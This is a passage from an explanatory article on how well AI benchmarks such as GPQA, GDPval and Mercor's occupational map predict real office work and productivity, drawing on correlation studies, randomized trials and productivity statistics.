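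Job-based tests can saturate even faster than exams. GPQA, an exam-style benchmark, was finished in late 2023, and Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, dates its saturation to the winter of 2025. GDPval appeared in September 2025, and OpenAI reported parity with the experts that December. Epoch's Tom Adamczewski had a similar experience with MirrorCode, in which an agent must rebuild a program without seeing its code. By the time the benchmark was nearly ready, models could already do many of the tasks he had expected to be hard.

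Burnham suggests interpreting a high score on any test to mean only that the model can do other tasks similar to those in the test. These are self-contained science questions for GPQA and self-contained assignments that end in a document for GDPval. The rule is sound but doesn't specify which tasks count as similar. Adamczewski said that if someone had told him in 2020 that AI would answer half of GPQA's questions, he would have predicted much larger economic effects than those that followed.

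### Where the tests are and where the jobs are

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, published in March 2026, Wang and colleagues compared what benchmarks test with what Americans do for a living. They sampled 10,288 examples from 43 agent benchmarks and had GPT-5 match each one to occupations and work activities in O*NET. In a manual check of 90 examples, people and the model agreed about 90% of the time.

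The examples were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Several other fields are mostly digital but hardly appear, so a lack of digital work elsewhere doesn't explain the concentration.

| Field | Share of tasks that are digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
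| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Wang and colleagues think that benchmark builders have chosen fields because their instructions are easy to write and their results are easy to check. The shares the researchers report depend partly on how they sampled. They stopped drawing examples from a benchmark once new ones added little variety, so WorkArena, which has 16,833 tasks, contributed only 300. If they had counted every task, a few very large and repetitive benchmarks would have dominated the distribution.

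GDPval had the widest coverage of any single benchmark, even though its public set has only 220 tasks. It covered 47.8% of the categories in the study's list of work domains, compared with 30.4% for TheAgentCompany and 8.7% for SWE-Lancer. One matching example is enough to count a category as covered, so these figures measure the variety of a benchmark's tasks, not how thoroughly it tests each field.

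In its October 2026 map of 29 benchmarks, Mercor used a stricter standard, counting a task as covered only if at least five test prompts matched it. By that standard, the benchmarks cover 924 of O*NET's 18,797 tasks, and 208 of 923 occupations have at least one covered task. Within the legal field, the benchmarks cover lawyers' tasks heavily but barely cover those of legal secretaries and court clerks, whose work is similarly exposed to AI. In healthcare, only 12 of 89 practitioner occupations have a covered task.

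Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no benchmark coverage. Much of that is presumably physical work that no office benchmark could include. Mercor also left out benchmarks that models have saturated and limited how many it took from each field, and it warns that any incomplete list makes coverage look lower than it is. It also has a commercial interest in the result, because it supplies AI companies with experts and would benefit if they paid for more evaluations. But Wang and colleagues, who work at universities, found the same general imbalance with a different set of benchmarks.

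### Do exam scores predict job-based scores?

Job-based tests are more expensive than exam-style benchmarks, and they would be unnecessary if exam scores predicted their results perfectly. Zhu examined this relationship in a July 2026 snapshot of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, using 96 model configurations that each had scores on twelve benchmarks. A configuration is a model at a particular setting, such as high reasoning effort. Eight of the benchmarks test abilities such as science knowledge, scientific coding and following instructions. Zhu classes the other four as economic: a test of command-line work, two tests of customer-service agents, and GDPval.

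The average rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.79, where 1 means two benchmarks rank the models identically and 0 means their rankings are unrelated. The economic benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with one another. Epoch AI found a similar median of 0.73 in its own collection, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

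Zhu then hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the differences between models. Summarizing each model's scores with three numbers instead of one raised this to 81%, and to 88% for GDPval alone. But the eleven predictors always included the other three economic benchmarks, so Zhu's test doesn't show how well exam scores alone would predict the economic ones.

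Release dates inflate these correlations because newer models beat older ones on nearly everything. In Zhu's data, release timing and model size alone explained 46% of the differences in scores on the economic benchmarks. Buyers usually choose among models released within a few months of one another, and for those models one benchmark score predicts another less well than the correlations suggest.

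*APTBench* (2025) found much weaker relationships. Scores on a mathematics test, a coding test and MMLU were a poor guide to scores on agent tasks. For example, Qwen3-235B-A22B had the highest MMLU score but did worse at command-line work than many models with lower MMLU scores. *APTBench* suggests that leading models' general scores had become too similar to tell them apart. These findings are compatible with Zhu's, because an exam that separates a strong model from a weak one can still be useless for choosing between two strong ones.

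Wan and colleagues' cheap questions fall in between. Within an occupation, their ranking of models correlated with GDPval's at 0.67 on average. In most comparisons, the questions predicted GDPval scores at least as well as general benchmarks did. This is encouraging for anyone who can't afford GDPval, but the comparison used only ten models, and a language model both wrote the questions and graded the answers.

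Whether the correlations will last depends partly on their cause, for which Epoch AI offers two explanations. Models may have some general ability that helps with everything, as people are sometimes thought to have. Or AI companies may work on many fields at once, for example by buying training data for each, so that scores rise together even without a general ability. In the second case, exam scores would poorly predict how models do in any occupation the companies had neglected, and Mercor's map suggests there could be many of these.

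### A general index beside office work

Epoch uses the correlations to combine many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI fits a curve that converts a model's index value into an expected score on each benchmark. A standard form of such a curve is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (index − d)))

where d is the index value at which a model would score 50%, and a sets how steeply the score rises around that point. The same index value can therefore go with very different scores. GPT-5 mini at medium effort has a value of about 142. In Epoch AI's data, it scored 78% on a mock version of a school mathematics contest but 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder test.

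Claude Fable 5.2 can hold the record on this index and still fall short of Epoch's standard for office work, because the record compares it with other models and the standard is based on what Epoch's staff produce. To estimate from the index when a model will meet that standard, Epoch would need a curve for office work like the ones it has for exams, and six models on about a dozen tasks are too few to fit one.

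### Parity on GDPval, little change in the statistics

In February 2026, Epoch AI observed that models had caught up with GDPval's experts while AI's economic effects remained small, and concluded that the benchmark was falling short as the early indicator OpenAI had wanted. *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn’t more efficient* (Bove, 2026) compares the situation with the 1980s, when the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

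Two measures of US productivity growth differ widely, and neither isolates the effect of AI. Output per hour rose by about 2.5% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, but Luck, in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, points to a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that rose by only 0.07%. This second measure is total factor productivity, adjusted for how hard companies work their existing staff and machines. Unlike output per hour, it also excludes growth that comes from having more equipment, so the two figures would differ even without that adjustment.

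Timing alone could explain much of the puzzle. OpenAI reported parity in December 2025, so companies could have used a model of that quality for at most four months of the year these figures cover. Fortune (2026) reports that new technologies typically take 20 to 30 years to spread across regions, occupations and firms, and that even a lag of three to five years for AI would be a huge change from the past.

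Wan and colleagues found evidence of slow adoption in individual tasks. They had a language model play a worker, break each O*NET task into steps and estimate how much time a chatbot would save on each step. For 79% of the tasks with predicted time savings of at least a quarter, people made little or no use of Claude. For example, online merchants calculate revenue and expenses, and a chatbot could write spreadsheet formulas and help reconcile bank statements. But people might be using another company's model for such tasks, and the simulated workers may overestimate the time saved.

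Some people don't use AI for a task because it wouldn't help much in their workplace. Wan and colleagues compared their simulation with an older method that asks a language model to rate whole tasks. For restaurant hosts who take reservations, the older method predicted that AI would save 80% to 100% of the time, and the simulation predicted at most 25%. A chatbot can write a polite message to a waiting customer, but the host still has to send it unless someone connects the chatbot to the restaurant's booking system and phone. Apart from physical work, the main obstacles that the simulation identified across all occupations included privacy rules and proprietary systems. GDPval avoids both by giving the model files it is allowed to read.

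The time professionals spend on review also limits the savings, as GDPval's figures showed. *Real AI Agents and Real Work* cites another estimate from the GDPval paper, that experts would work about 40% faster if they let AI try first, corrected it a couple of times and did the work themselves when that failed. At that speed, a task would take about 71% (1/1.4) as long.

A rough calculation shows how small the total effect could be even if GDPval's tasks were perfectly realistic. Suppose AI can help with the 10% of US working hours that Mercor counts as covered by benchmarks, and saves 29% of the time on them. If every worker used it, the saving would be

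0.10 × 0.29 = 2.9%

of all working hours. If they used it for only a fifth of that work, roughly the share of promising tasks for which Wan and colleagues found noticeable use of Claude, the saving would be about 0.6%. Spread over two or three years, that would be very hard to detect in the national statistics. The true figure could be higher, because AI also helps with work that no benchmark covers, and the 40% estimate comes from 2025 models.

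Time saved on a task also doesn't always lead to more output. If AI halves the time for 40% of a job, the worker finishes in 80% of the time and could produce up to 25% more, but only if the rest of the work can increase too. The bookkeeping clerk at the furniture manufacturer could finish her invoices before lunch, and the company might still sell no more furniture. Extra output may also have no value. *Real AI Agents and Real Work* describes asking Claude to make 17 presentations from one corporate memo. Nobody needed that many, though a grader might have approved of each one.

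The weak productivity figures are therefore poor evidence that GDPval is misleading. They would probably be about as weak if the benchmark were accurate, because too few people have used strong enough models for long enough. Models that did very well on GDPval still failed most Remote Labor Index projects and produced office work that Epoch would have sent back. These results are better evidence because they measure the work more directly, and they support the view that GDPval's tasks are easier than much of what professionals do.

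Burnham also disputes that AI's effects have been small. He cites the enormous investment in AI and fast-growing revenue from customers as signs that AI is as important as the benchmarks suggested. Revenue is good evidence that people find the products useful, but they may pay for a chatbot that makes their work more pleasant without making it faster.

### What happens when people use AI at work

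A randomized trial can measure several of these things at once. Researchers randomly assign workers or tasks to a group that uses AI or one that doesn't, then compare the results. These results include the time workers spend instructing the AI and checking and repairing its work, which a benchmark can only estimate.

METR ran such a trial in 2025 with 16 experienced software developers working on projects they knew well. They took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, yet afterward believed that it had made them faster. The slowdown clashes with benchmark scores from the time, which showed that models could already fix many software bugs by themselves. But those benchmarks measured whether an agent's work passed a test, while the trial measured whether AI sped up developers who already knew the code and could work without it. The tools are now old, so the slowdown is weak evidence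 about current agents. The developers' mistake about their own speed is still a warning for companies that measure AI's benefits by asking their staff. Adamczewski had this mistake in mind when he guessed that AI doubled his speed in building benchmarks and added that people are bad at estimating such gains.

Other studies are more favorable. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #2* concludes that enough studies now support the claim that AI speeds up many tasks, but that checking AI output, narrow metrics and slow-moving organizations often keep the savings from showing up in a company's financial results. Wan and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed, with several small studies finding meaningful productivity gains and a few finding none. These findings fit the benchmarks reasonably well, because AI mostly does speed up some parts of many jobs, as scores on self-contained tasks suggest it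 should.

Firms may also gain from AI in ways that a benchmark of existing work can't measure. A study of companies that use AI, published by the Japanese economic research institute RIETI, found that the gains seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. The net effect on employment was small in the near term, though larger firms made bigger reductions and firms shifted from routine clerical work toward skilled technical roles. GDPval's estimates of time and cost savings cover only making the same deliverable faster or at lower cost, so they would miss a new product that the company couldn't develop before. The RIETI study is weaker evidence of cause and effect than a randomized trial, because companies choose whether to adopt AI and those that do may already have been growing faster.

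An employer can run a small trial without economists. Every Monday for 40 weeks, the furniture manufacturer could toss a coin to decide whether the clerk checks her invoices alone or starts from an agent's list. If her time usually varies by about 15 minutes from week to week, 20 Mondays of each kind would be enough to measure the average difference to within about nine minutes either way. The trial would be much less useful for measuring costly mistakes. A supplier might send a duplicate bill only every couple of months, so each group might include just one or two, and a single missed duplicate would decide the result.

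A benchmark is better than a workplace trial for measuring rare mistakes, such as missing a duplicate record, because its builder can plant a duplicate in every test. If an agent catches 95 of 100 planted duplicates, the company knows how often it missed them and can compare that rate with a clerk's on the same records. The company still needs a trial to measure how much of the clerk's time the agent saves.

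### What exams still do better

Exam-style questions can also help explain why an agent failed a job-based task. An agent that misses the duplicate invoice may have misread a scanned page, lost track of an earlier invoice among the 60, or noticed the match and considered it unimportant. The job-based score is the same in all three cases. A hundred short questions about scanned invoices, each with one correct answer, would show within minutes whether reading is the problem. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) makes a similar case for keeping reasoning tests, since agents may fail at longer work because they can't reason through problems along the way.

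A simple test can reveal a weakness that matters at work. At a staff gathering, Epoch employees laid out the labeled parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models to find the step in the instruction manual where each part first appears. The best models got about 40% right. The task has little commercial value, but the result suggests a weakness in visual and spatial reasoning that could also cause errors in an architectural drawing or a repair. A project that required the same skill would take far longer to grade and would test many other skills at once.

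Exam scores are also easier to compare across years. Researchers can give a new model the same questions that an old one answered in 2023 and mark them with the same answer key. Job-based tests change more often, because builders replace leaked tasks, websites disappear and graders change. Epoch can extend its index back over many years largely because so many models have scores on the same cheap tests.

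These advantages mostly depend on the best models not already scoring near the maximum. Once they do, the exam can still show that a new model has become worse at something basic, but it can't show which of the best models is better. Epoch recommends making new tests harder by dropping one feature of the old ones at a time, such as text-only questions, short tasks or easy grading. The furniture question drops only the text-only format, so each part still has one correct answer and a program can mark it.
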